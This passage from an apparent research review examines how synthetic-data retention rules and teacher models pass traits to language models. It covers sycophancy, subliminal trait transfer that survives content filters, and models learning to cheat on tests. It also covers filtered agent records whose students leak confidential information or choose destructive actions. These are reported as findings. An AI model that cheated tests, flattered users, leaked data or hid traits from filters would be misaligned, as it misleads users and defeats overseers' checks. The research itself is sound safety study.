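Taori and Hashimoto also give a limit on how far bias can grow. In their setup, people add *m* new examples in each round and the model adds *k*. If a model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, then under their assumptions the total drift never exceeds δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*. With equal numbers of human and model examples the limit is 2δ, and with nine model examples for each human one it is 10δ. In their experiments, a loop of image classifiers stayed stable, while gender bias grew quickly in a system that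 labelled people's roles in pictures. In a language model, toxicity and repetition both increased, more so when the model searched for the most probable text than when it sampled.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) ran chains of image generators and classifiers on photographs of faces. In one experiment, accuracy fell by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data. The team then chose training batches to represent each combination of group and label, which reduced the unfairness. This selection rule required labels for the groups it was meant to protect.

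*LLM See, LLM Do*, by Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), reports a similar study of language models. The researchers trained student models on teacher models' answers to 52,000 ordinary prompts, without selecting for any trait. Toxicity rose by at least 8% in five of six student-teacher pairings, and one score for bias about disability rose from 7.71% to 13.88%. The students didn't always become more like their teachers, and some became less biased after learning from a more biased one. Training also affected how students judged text. A Llama model trained on text from Mixtral, another developer's model, came to prefer answers from Mixtral's family slightly more often, at 54.9%, up from 52.6%. If a developer used such a student to judge which outputs to keep in the next round, its teacher would have influenced the retention rule.

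Researchers have since turned to opinions, deference, and the differences between training methods. But Liu and colleagues followed values through only one generation of student models, so their study doesn't test what many rounds would do.

### Changing only what is kept

To isolate the effect of a retention rule, researchers have to compare it with random selection from the same candidates. Shimabucoro's team did this in the second half of their study. For each prompt, they had either ten candidates from one model or candidates from five different models. They trained one copy of a model on the least toxic candidates and another on randomly chosen ones, then repeated the comparison using the longest candidates. They measured toxicity by the most toxic text a model was likely to produce, and length in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

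| Model trained | Source of candidates | Toxicity: before / random / least toxic kept | Length: before / random / longest kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | One model | 71.7 / 68.1 / 50.7 | 196 / 184 / 211 |
| Mixtral | One model | 65.2 / 70.3 / 43.2 | 148 / 290 / 313 |
| Llama 2 7B | Five models | 71.7 / 70.5 / 42.7 | 196 / 344 / 326 |
| Mixtral | Five models | 65.2 / 72.6 / 42.5 | 148 / 303 / 321 |

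The difference between the first two numbers in each cell is the effect of imitating the candidates at all, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the retention rule. For toxicity, imitation changed the score by 1 to 7 points, and the rule lowered it by 17 to 30. For length, the rule changed the average by no more than 27 tokens, while imitation added more than 140 in three of the four cases. In one case, a model trained on the longest answers wrote less than one trained on random answers, which is hard to explain.

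This is good evidence that a rule alone can change a trait substantially. But the team chose each rule to change the trait they then measured. They acknowledge that selecting on one measure could have shifted other traits, which they didn't monitor. Those are the traits a developer worried about hidden effects most needs to know about.

In another group of experiments, researchers selected pairs of answers from ordinary preference data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, give a model an instruction describing some behaviour, measure how much the instruction increases its preference for the better answer in each pair, and keep the pairs with the largest increases. Most pairs are only faintly connected with the behaviour, but thousands of these connections can add up. According to Syla and Li's lecture notes of the same title (2026), the team first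 removed examples directly related to the behaviour.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used this method to keep 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, about 3.4%. One selection targeted sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and another targeted harmful behaviour. Training on the selected pairs increased the intended trait more than training on a random subset did, including in models unrelated to the one that scored the pairs. Here again, the researchers designed the rule to produce the trait. An ordinary quality filter would make such a selection only by accident, and the effect would probably be much weaker.

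### Reversing the labels

The Olmo 3 data includes pairs of answers that GPT-4.1 judged and 125,000 pairs made by a simpler rule. For these, the Olmo team always preferred the answer from Qwen3-32B, a fairly large model, to the one from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, regardless of what the answers said.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how this kind of data affected the smaller Olmo 3 model. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to each answer in eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to a flat statement that the answer was wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after DPO on the full preference set.

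The team then trained on only the simple pairs, once with the original labels and once with the labels reversed, so that the tiny model's answers were marked as preferred. The original labels produced a rate of 35% and the reversed labels 0.6%. The prompts, the text and the training method stayed the same, so the difference must come from which answer the rule marked as preferred.

The result matters even though no developer would adopt the reversed rule, which would teach the model to write like a much weaker one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B on the same test. Selecting a strong model's answers also selects for whatever else distinguishes it from the weak one, which here included giving in to users.

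Reading the answers wouldn't have revealed this. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.93% of the preferred answers and 6.41% of the rejected ones. The covariance formula, applied to visible agreement, would have predicted a small fall in deference, but the model learned something this measure of agreement didn't capture.

No published study seems to have tested whether models end up with different values when their training data is selected by an ordinary rule, such as a correctness test, rather than at random from the same candidates. Shimabucoro's design and Blank's test would be enough for such a study. Until someone runs one, the claim that ordinary rules change values rests on theory and on experiments with unusual rules.

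### Selecting against sycophancy

Developers can also use selection to change values on purpose. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wanted models to stop siding with users who ask for advice about conflicts with other people. These questions have no reference answer, so the researchers designed a selection rule based on vetoes.

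For each prompt, a frozen copy of the model names three people whom the user's actions might affect. The model being trained writes ten candidate replies, some from those people's points of view. The frozen copy labels each reply as endorsing the user or pushing back, then simulates whether the user and each affected person would accept that stance. Training favours replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone vetoes. The team uses "rejection sampling" only for a step in testing, where a judge discards replies that ignore the user's question and the model tries again. Vetoes filter replies in a similar way during training, but the vetoed replies stay in the data as examples to avoid.

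Endorsement of users who said they intended to do harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. Where Reddit users had judged someone to be in the wrong, the model took that person's side 34.1% of the time, down from 75.0%. These are large improvements, though the endorsement figures count only replies that took an explicit side. The team's main test model, Qwen3-8B, took an explicit side in 15.7% of the cases involving harm before training and in 85.5% afterwards.

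The rule had side effects. On the Reddit questions, the trained model more often blamed people readers had considered blameless. Some models also began to reply as if they were someone in the dispute, describing their own hurt feelings. The vetoes depended on a reply's stance and not on who seemed to be speaking, which is probably why such replies got through. The team needed an extra round of training to remove the habit.

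They also tried a rule that preferred neutral replies. The resulting model took an explicit side in only 0.6% of the cases involving harm, but it could still reassure users in ways the rule didn't count as endorsement. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, it replied, "Your feelings are valid", and didn't address the cheating.

### Do other causes matter more than the rule?

A sceptic could accept these results and still think the retention rule affects later models' values much less than the generator, the prompts and the reward do.

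Good evidence supports parts of this objection. Shimabucoro's team found that the choice of base model affected a student's preferences as a judge more than the training text did. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that filtering had only a limited effect on the political content of large web datasets. The stances in the data correlated strongly with those of the models (*r* = 0.88), although a correlation doesn't establish causation. If filters barely change the mixture, the original sources probably matter more than the filtering.

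Rewards also matter, as the goblin case showed. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) replaced a single reward with separate ones for resisting pressure and for using evidence. This reduced one form of sycophancy by up to 17 points, even though training hadn't included that form of pressure. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), reinforcement learning worked better against sycophancy than methods based on supervised fine-tuning. These results show that rewards can have a powerful effect, but neither comparison varied the retention rule, so they don't show that rewards are more powerful than rules.

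The training method can change how much a rule matters. When Blank's team used supervised fine-tuning on only the preferred answers, sycophancy rose less than half as much as it did with DPO. Six other methods that, like DPO, learn by comparing good and bad answers raised it at least as much as DPO did. The results from reversed labels are therefore weaker evidence about a developer who keeps the good answers and discards the rest, as DeepSeek did for R1.

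Still, the objection does not hold in general. In Shimabucoro's experiments, the retention rule affected toxicity far more than imitation did, but in most cases it affected length far less. Their relative influence depends on the trait and on how much the candidate outputs for each prompt differ in it.

The causes also overlap. By preferring Qwen3-32B's answers, the Olmo team chose a generator and a retention rule in one step. Blank's team trained 15 models on pairs from different teachers, and the ratio of the preferred teacher's sycophancy to the rejected teacher's accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students. That ratio depends on both which models wrote the answers and which model's answers the rule preferred. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy should therefore probably check which models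 supply the preferred and rejected answers before rewriting the judge's instructions. Blank and colleagues recommend that the two sets of answers come from models with similar levels of sycophancy.

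## Which traits survive a filter that reads the outputs?

Training on the Olmo preference pairs made a model more sycophantic, even though a judge found no more agreement with users in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Cloud, Le and colleagues had already tested a more extreme case in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), using training text that contained no words.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. A typical prompt gives a few three-digit numbers and asks for more. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the instruction about owls, and ask it to name its favourite animal.

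*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that Cloud's student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. The effect also appeared when the teacher models wrote code or worked through mathematics problems. Teacher models that Cloud's team had trained to be broadly harmful also passed on their harmfulness through numbers, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations.

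Keeping only numbers is about as strict as a content-based retention rule can be. None of the kept lists mentions owls, so selection can't have raised the share of text that favours them. In the Price equation, the whole rise in the preference for owls therefore belongs to the second term, which measures the difference between the kept data and the model that learns from them.

### Why shared weights matter

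Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about one small step of training. Suppose a teacher and a student start with identical weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, in the direction that most reduces its error on some task, such as naming owls. On an unrelated input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a matrix showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

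η *J*^T *J*Δ

where η is the step size and *J*^T is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

Δ · (η *J*^T *J*Δ) = η |*J*Δ|²

which can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on these inputs unchanged. Since the teacher moved in the direction that improves the naming of owls, a student that moves partly the same way will also improve at it, at least for small steps. The inputs don't have to concern owls.

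A student with different weights has a different matrix, *J*′. If its outputs initially matched the teacher's, the overlap would be proportional to (*J*′Δ) · (*J*Δ), which can be positive or negative. An invented model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Its number output is 2*a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *a*. Training raises the teacher's *a* by 0.1, so its number output rises by 0.2. The smallest change that lets an identical student match this rise adds 0.08 to *a* and 0.04 to *b*, so the student acquires most of the teacher's increase in liking for owls. If a different student's number output is *b* − 2*a*, the smallest change that matches the same rise lowers *a* by 0.08, so its liking for owls falls.

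*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the student's first step, and that the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) found that the alignment lasted over many steps, but in a small model trained on handwritten digits. A more awkward problem is that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to Cloud's owl-loving teacher, which had the same weights as the student and differed only in its instructions, so Δ was zero.

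In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. When they removed this vector while the teacher was writing, its lists passed on almost none of the preference to the student. When they added the vector without the instruction, the lists did pass on the preference. Training had given the student a similar vector.

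This account helps predict which traits will survive. For 16 animals, Blank's team measured how strongly the vector alone changed the model's stated favourite, and this correlated with how strongly the student acquired the preference (0.75). Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students didn't acquire those preferences. Peacocks were a partial exception, because their vector worked well but the student showed the preference only after ten passes through the data, not after two. Testing after a short training run can therefore miss a trait that would appear with longer training.

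Transfer also depends on the kind of task the teacher performs. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transfer in eight further kinds of task, but when teachers wrote summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost completely and a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

### Text that contradicts the trait

Few developers train chatbots on lists of numbers. Gisler and colleagues used paraphrases of ordinary sentences, so the meaning of each was fixed in advance. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness. The team kept only those above 0.95 and removed words connected with the animal. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases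 and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases by a teacher model given no favourite animal.

Preference rose by 19.1 percentage points for dolphins, 11.1 for eagles, and between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves. It rose by 3.6 points for owls, which could have been chance, although Cloud's team got their best-known result with owls.

The team then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, such as a sentence calling them vicious bullies. Training on the faithful paraphrases still raised students' preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. In the same test with eagles, the preference rose by 12.8 points. A further check found that the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in about 0.3% of the dolphin paraphrases, probably too few to explain the increased preference for dolphins.

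This shows that a filter for meaning can work almost perfectly and still let a preference through. It's weaker evidence that opposing text can't cancel a preference, because students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults didn't come to like dolphins any less. The insults themselves seem to have had little influence, and sincere arguments against dolphins might have had more.

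### Do the teacher and student have to be related?

Cloud's team found little transfer between unrelated models, as the theorem suggests. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran the most systematic test since then in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used families of small models whose makers had varied the starting weights and the order of the training data, and passed animal preferences between them through numbers. For each pairing, the table gives the share of students that favoured the animal more than every control student did, and the median rise among those students.

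| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer exceeded chance in every row, so it doesn't require shared weights. But shared weights make a very large difference, and so do later changes to them. Changing only the order of the data cut the median from 35.3 to 6.0. Tencent's robotics team trained an earlier saved version of the model that wrote its examples, which is close to the top row. Olmo 3 was trained on outputs from Qwen and DeepSeek models, which is closer to the bottom. The strongest transfer between different models also tended to follow long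 training that damaged the students' general use of language, which a developer would probably notice.

Tang's team also found part of the hidden signal. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random in those proportions. In one family of models, the random lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect. No single list contained anything unusual, so a filter that checks outputs one at a time would have found nothing, though a count over the whole dataset could have shown the skew. In a second family, the random lists produced only 5 to 36% of the effect, and in earlier tests on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of it. In those models the signal must depend more on the order of the numbers.

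Nief and colleagues are more sceptical. They call the effect a fragile artefact of LoRA because it disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Tang's team has since produced the effect with full fine-tuning, so the title of Nief's paper is too strong.

Nief's finding about context is more useful to developers. One student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, compared with 13.0% under no system prompt and 0.9% under one that called it Qwen. A developer who tested this student under the wrong prompt would conclude that it had learned nothing.

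Ordinary prose seems to carry traits between model families more easily than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) reports that a Gemma model's fondness for subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Stalin passed to Qwen and OLMo models through short answers to everyday questions. The researchers had removed references to each subject using keywords and a judge that had been told what to look for. They concede that the transfer wasn't strictly subliminal, because faint associations remained, such as New York answers that recommended public transport as a solution to climate change.

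Stricter filtering sometimes changed what the student learned. After the judge removed more of the Catholic data, the student tended to favour Eastern Orthodoxy instead, and students trained on the Stalin data often preferred Lenin. A developer who tested only for the original preference would have overestimated how well the filter worked.

### Honest solutions that taught cheating

A trait that is visible in the outputs can also survive if the rule tests for something else. In August 2025 researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. A program could pass that test only by cheating, with a special case written for it. The prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat in this way, and the model cheated 28% of the time.

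To keep only honest solutions, the researchers then drew ten candidates for each problem, chose honest ones where they could and discarded any cheating that remained. They also read many of the examples and removed two or three cheating solutions that the judge model had missed. This left 146 examples.

The kept solutions were all honest, but the effect of training on them depended on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini cheated less after training on examples that included the original prompt, which encouraged cheating. When the examples left out that encouragement, the model cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training.

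The reasoning before each solution probably explains this. The teacher mentioned the tests in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one of them as wrong in 20%. A student trained without the original prompt couldn't learn that such thoughts were a response to it, so it learned to have them unprompted and sometimes acted on them.

Results from other models support this explanation. Training GPT-4o on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions without the prompt also made it cheat more. The same training made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini cheat less. These two models already cheated often, so they presumably had less to learn about considering cheating and more to learn about deciding against it. Still, every model cheated more when trained without the prompt than with it.

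The researchers concluded from this that the effect wasn't purely subliminal. They are probably right, but all the models came from OpenAI, and Cloud's team had found some hidden transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would be a better test.

The researchers also say that this is almost certainly not why the most advanced models cheat. Developers rarely encourage cheating and then delete the encouragement, and the team confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it. The experiment still shows that a rule can classify every answer correctly and yet select reasoning that leads to wrong answers later. A judge could have caught much of this reasoning if its instructions had covered it. Tencent's critic, for instance, already reads the reasoning, though it looks for other faults.

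### Removing harmful actions from agents' data

Developers also train models on records of AI agents completing tasks by calling software tools. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 such records that included harmful steps, such as shutting down another agent's process. Gemini then removed those steps to make a second set, and wrote a third set that was harmless from the start. Dixit trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B on each set and put them in a scenario where they could leak confidential information.

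| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| Same records, harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| A public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the instruction to write harmful records affected everything Gemini wrote, so that the harmless steps carried the same disposition. Some of the gap has a simpler explanation. The instructions for the harmful records required tools for monitoring resources, and the filter was instructed to leave each record's list of available tools unchanged. The filtered records therefore still listed tools that there was no particular reason to include in the harmless set. The leaking test also used a single scenario,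 and none of the models schemed in a separate set of tests.

The difference between Gemini and Claude as generators is modest, but both were given the same tasks and instructions. Even if a developer's filter approved every record from both, the choice of generator could affect how the student behaved.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for tasks that gave no reason to delete anything. They discarded every plan that contained a destructive word or tool. On ambiguous tasks, student models trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

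Some of that rise came from the teacher's terse format, which taught students to act at once. When a teacher used the same format but preferred reversible actions, its students chose destructive ones 6.9% of the time. Results for the destructive teacher's students also varied widely across the three training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8%. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, the average rise was only 9.3 points, and one run in three fell below the baseline.

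The filter rejected 39% to 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but hardly any from the control teachers. In one run, plans survived for only 22 of the 60 prompts. Dang and colleagues suggest that the selection of prompts could itself carry the trait, because it depends on where the teacher tended to delete things. If so, a judge could correctly approve every remaining plan and still miss the signal the filter created. The evidence for this is weak. Runs that kept less data tended to produce more destructive students, but the pattern could be due to chance, and larger models passed on the trait even when the filter kept most of their plans.

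Traits that somebody plants on purpose can survive filtering too, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer*.

### What a content rule can control

A content rule can control what the kept text contains, as far as its test is accurate. It has much less control over what a model learns from that text. Developers can make the rule catch more by judging the reasoning as well as the answer, and by counting patterns across the whole set. But reading Gisler's paraphrases one by one would not have shown which teacher had the preference for dolphins.

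How much this matters for ordinary training data is uncertain. Most of these teachers had strong, artificial traits, and many of the students learned only from their outputs. A generator with a mild political leaning would probably pass on less of it, particularly to an unrelated model. Still, in Liu and colleagues' experiments based on Pew's opinion surveys, student models that learned only from a teacher's answers to unrelated questions leaned towards the group the teacher favoured, so the effect extends beyond favourite animals.

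If the text doesn't show a trait, a developer has to check the text's provenance, the record of who created it and in what circumstances. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking provenance for synthetic data and testing the generator for unwanted traits. The record should include the exact version of the generator and whether it shares a base model with the student, since transfer is strongest between copies of the same model. The EU's template already asks for the generator's name.

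The record should also include the generator's instructions, especially any that the developer left out of the training examples. Training on the same 146 honest solutions made GPT-4o-mini cheat more or less depending on whether the encouragement to cheat stayed in the examples, and nobody could tell which would happen from the solutions alone. Neither California's law nor the EU's template requires developers to disclose these instructions. A developer already has them when it generates the data, so keeping them takes almost no effort. Recovering a hidden trait from the data afterwards is much harder, although Hu and colleagues, among others, have built tools that sometimes can.

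The record should also include the share of candidates that the rule rejected. In Dang's experiment, the rejected plans were the clearest evidence of what the teacher was like, and a developer who kept only the clean plans would have discarded it.

Provenance is a limited safeguard, because a generator's name doesn't reveal its traits. Even testing the generator doesn't fully show what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on documents that praised bears, and found that teachers with about the same fondness for bears passed on quite different amounts of it. Teachers whose documents put the praise at the end passed on much more than those whose documents put it at the start. A developer may therefore also need to know about a generator's training data to predict what it will pass on. Outsiders don't have that information for some generators, including DeepSeek's intermediate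 model.

But a record of the data's provenance can be useful long after the training run. When OpenAI's staff traced the spread of goblins, they could search the training data for the word. A trait that leaves no telltale words in the data can't be found that way. If a developer discovers such a trait in a generator, the provenance record may be the only way to work out which later models learned from that generator.

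## Who should set the rules?

A provenance record helps a developer trace an unwanted trait, but somebody first has to decide which traits are unwanted. The developer could decide alone or leave the decision to a professional reviewer, the people affected, its users, a public authority, or a model that applies a written standard.

The earlier invented example helps to compare these options. Its rule kept 60% of deferential answers and 40% of the rest, and ten rounds without reference data raised the deferential share from 10% to 86.5%. Suppose the developer had only told a judge model to keep thorough and helpful answers, and nobody intended the tilt toward deference. Deference is often harmless because users are frequently right, but suppose these users are mistaken about something important, such as whether they can safely stop taking a medicine. Whoever sets the rule should be likely to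 notice the tilt and have a reason to correct it.

### The developer alone

Developers know their own systems, have the rejected candidates, and can replace a faulty judge the same afternoon. Outsiders would have little to add to many rules, such as removing empty outputs. OpenAI's staff traced the spread of goblin references to a reward and removed that reward without needing anyone's permission.

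Deference in synthetic training data is hard to spot because no single word gives it away. The developer's motives are a bigger worry. Many users like answers that agree with them, so a developer who notices the deference may have a commercial reason to keep it.

A defender could argue that flattery is bad for business in the long run because people stop trusting a model that misleads them, but this holds only when users find out. Someone who stops taking a medicine because a model reassured them, and then falls ill, may blame the illness rather than the model.

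### A professional reviewer

In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2020) argue that collecting data for machine learning should become a specialism with its own procedures, modelled on those of archives. Archivists they interviewed at the Hoover Archives described four levels of decision. Committees handle the first two, and professional staff handle the others. The last column of the table below adds a rough equivalent for synthetic data.

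| Level | At the Hoover Archives | For synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Which subjects to document | What the model is for and what it should favour |
| Collection policy | What to collect and where to look | Which kinds of prompt to use, in what shares, and which generators |
| Appraisal | Whether a set of sources is rare, authentic and valuable enough | Whether to use a batch of candidates at all |
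| Processing | Which items to discard as private or irrelevant | Which candidates to keep |

Archivists record their decisions and evaluations as they go, partly so that later users can see how the collection came about. Jo and Gebru wrote that such layers of review were "unheard of in ML data collection", and they accepted that adding them would take time and money.

Developers' published recipes mostly describe the bottom row. The tilt toward deference would arise there too, in the judge's scores. But a reviewer who found it could call it a fault only if the mission included correcting mistaken users. A published policy therefore gives the reviewer grounds to object. A professional body can also give reviewers some protection, because an archivist who breaks its code of conduct may lose their membership. Jo and Gebru hope a similar arrangement would help data collectors resist employers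 who want them to lower their standards.

Since 2020, researchers have mostly used the comparison with archives to criticise and grade datasets. In *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) treat the filtering of pretraining data, the mostly web text that a model learns from first, as a form of appraisal. They found that most dataset creators explain little about how or why they made their choices. In *New Open-Access Article*, Pejathaya (2026) summarises an argument by the information scholar Frances Corry that archival ideas helped shape the forms AI researchers fill in to describe their datasets.

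The most practical attempt so far is a scoring rubric. *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 25 datasets and found that machine-learning researchers struggled to apply curators' principles, partly because the two fields use some of the same words differently. *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024) brought the total to 60 datasets, all from a leading machine-learning conference. Among the last 30, ten from each year, the median dataset met 78% of the minimum standards in 2021, 67% in 2022 and 61% in 2023. Ten datasets a year are too few to establish a decline, but the sample showed no improvement even though the conference had tightened its requirements. *A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* found that the origins of datasets were often unclear because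 their creators described filtering ambiguously.

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose that the conference appoint reviewers for documentation and consider their findings when deciding which papers to accept. This comes closer than the other work to giving reviewers real authority. A review took about an hour on average in the later rounds, which would be short enough even for a rule that changed every week. But these reviewers would grade the documentation rather than the rule, so a clear and complete description of the deferential rule would pass unless they also looked at which candidates the rule had rejected.

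Professional reviewers can also ignore their own policy, as happened at the US National Archives.

### A public authority

Federal agencies in the United States create billions of records a year, according to a notice from the National Archives, and they can't destroy those they no longer need without a review. An agency first drafts a records schedule, which states how long it will keep each class of records before destroying them. An appraiser at the National Archives assesses the draft, and the National Archives then publishes a notice inviting comments. Its head, the Archivist of the United States, decides whether the records have enough "administrative, legal, research, or other value" to keep for longer.

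People who wanted to comment on a proposed records schedule used to have to request a copy after reading a one-sentence description of it, according to the National Archives' *Modernizing the Proposed Records Schedule Commenting Process* (2019). The National Archives now posts schedules and appraisal reports online, as *Getting Notifications When Schedules Are Open for Comment* describes. PRIA's *Archives Pulls Plug on Botched Records Comment Link* (2026), a summary of a federal notice, gives the comment period as 45 days.

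In October 2015 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) proposed a schedule for eleven kinds of records about the people it detains. The dispute that followed ended in court, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2021) recounts it. ICE had wanted to keep its reviews of deaths in custody permanently. The National Archives' appraiser thought they didn't warrant it and suggested about 50 years, and ICE then proposed 20. In June 2017 the appraiser recommended approval in a four-page memo. The appraiser dismissed five kinds of records as having "little or no research value" and didn't assess the research value of files on sexual abuse.

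The National Archives asked for comments that July and received about 25,000, of which 23,758 supported a petition from the American Civil Liberties Union. Most commenters wanted it to reject the schedule or keep the most sensitive records. The Archives lengthened some retention periods and asked for comments again in June 2019.

| Records | ICE's first proposal | Changed after comments to | Court's decision |
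|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual abuse and assault files | 20 years | 25 years | Reconsider |
| Reviews of deaths in custody | Permanent | 20 years for one office's files, permanent for another's | Reconsider the 20-year files |
| Files on detainees held in segregation | 3 years | 7 years | Reconsider |
| Calls to a detention hotline | 5 years | 7 years | Reconsider |
| Weekly reports on detention facilities | 3 years | – | Reconsider |
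| Escape reports | 7 years | – | Approval stands |

Some commenters were already using such records. Two professors at Durham University in England sent in a paper based on documents they had requested from detention centres. The National Archives answered that it expected research use to be "more contemporary rather than many years into the future". It did not explain why, and it approved the schedule in December 2019.

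A watchdog group, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, sued with others. On 12 March 2021 the court found that the National Archives' approval of the schedule was arbitrary for five kinds of records. The agency's own policy lists questions that its staff "must address", and the first is how significant the records are for research. The staff hadn't shown that they had considered this, and they hadn't properly answered the people who raised it. Mehta (2021), the judge in the case, cancelled the schedule for those records and told the National Archives to reconsider, but didn't specify how long ICE should keep them.

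The case weakens the argument for relying on professional reviewers. Trained archivists skipped the first question in their own policy, and they were less protective of the death reviews than the agency whose conduct those files recorded. But the policy was public, so outsiders could point to the question and a court could enforce the policy. A professional reviewer is probably worth having if someone else can challenge the review.

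A public authority could give people that right for retention rules by requiring developers to publish their reasons and answer objections. But governments have their own preferences about what models tell people, and an official who could reject a rule for favouring deference could also demand one that favours the government's politics. One safeguard is to regulate only the procedure, not the content, much as the court did. Even a law limited to procedure might be struck down in the United States, where xAI is challenging California's far milder disclosure law as compelled speech.

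Public comment alone would probably miss the deferential rule. The escape reports stayed on the schedule because nobody had told the National Archives that the reports had research value. Similarly, if a developer published a rule for keeping thorough and helpful answers, few people would object unless they knew that deferential answers survived more often than others.

### The people affected

Caswell's argument that people subject to an institution notice things its officials miss applies well to the detention records. The National Archives told commenters that it valued records of high-level decisions above "inclusive perspectives". It added that complaints that had gone through the agency's procedures were more likely to merit permanent retention because they had been investigated more fully. By that standard, a detainee's hotline call that nobody followed up would count for less, although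 a historian may most want to know about that failure.

Jo and Gebru describe archives that give such groups more control. Mukurtu, a system built for Indigenous communities, lets people upload their own material, mark what is sensitive and choose who may see or circulate it. Jo and Gebru suggest that people who contribute to training datasets could have similar options.

Deference is difficult because it requires finding the group to defer to. Detainees are easy to identify, yet the comments the court quoted came from members of Congress, campaigners, professors and archivists. People harmed by a deferential model are scattered, and most don't know that a model misled them. Some are also harmed by answers that somebody else received, as when a user's advice about a quarrel can hurt the user's partner. Critics of community archives add that quality drops as the number of contributors grows.

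A developer could avoid part of this problem by setting up panels for particular subjects. People who once stopped a treatment because of bad advice could judge answers about medicines, and they would have good reason to mark down false reassurance. This seems workable for a few subjects where mistakes are serious, but it would be much harder for ordinary conversation. A developer that chooses the panel can also choose people who are unlikely to cause trouble.

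### Users, through their choices

OpenAI built GPT-2's training data from about eight million web documents. Jo and Gebru describe the rule, which took pages linked from Reddit posts that had at least three more upvotes than downvotes. OpenAI therefore did not have to judge each document or claim to know better than its readers. Ratings of chatbot answers have the same appeal, because a user often knows better than any committee whether an explanation helped.

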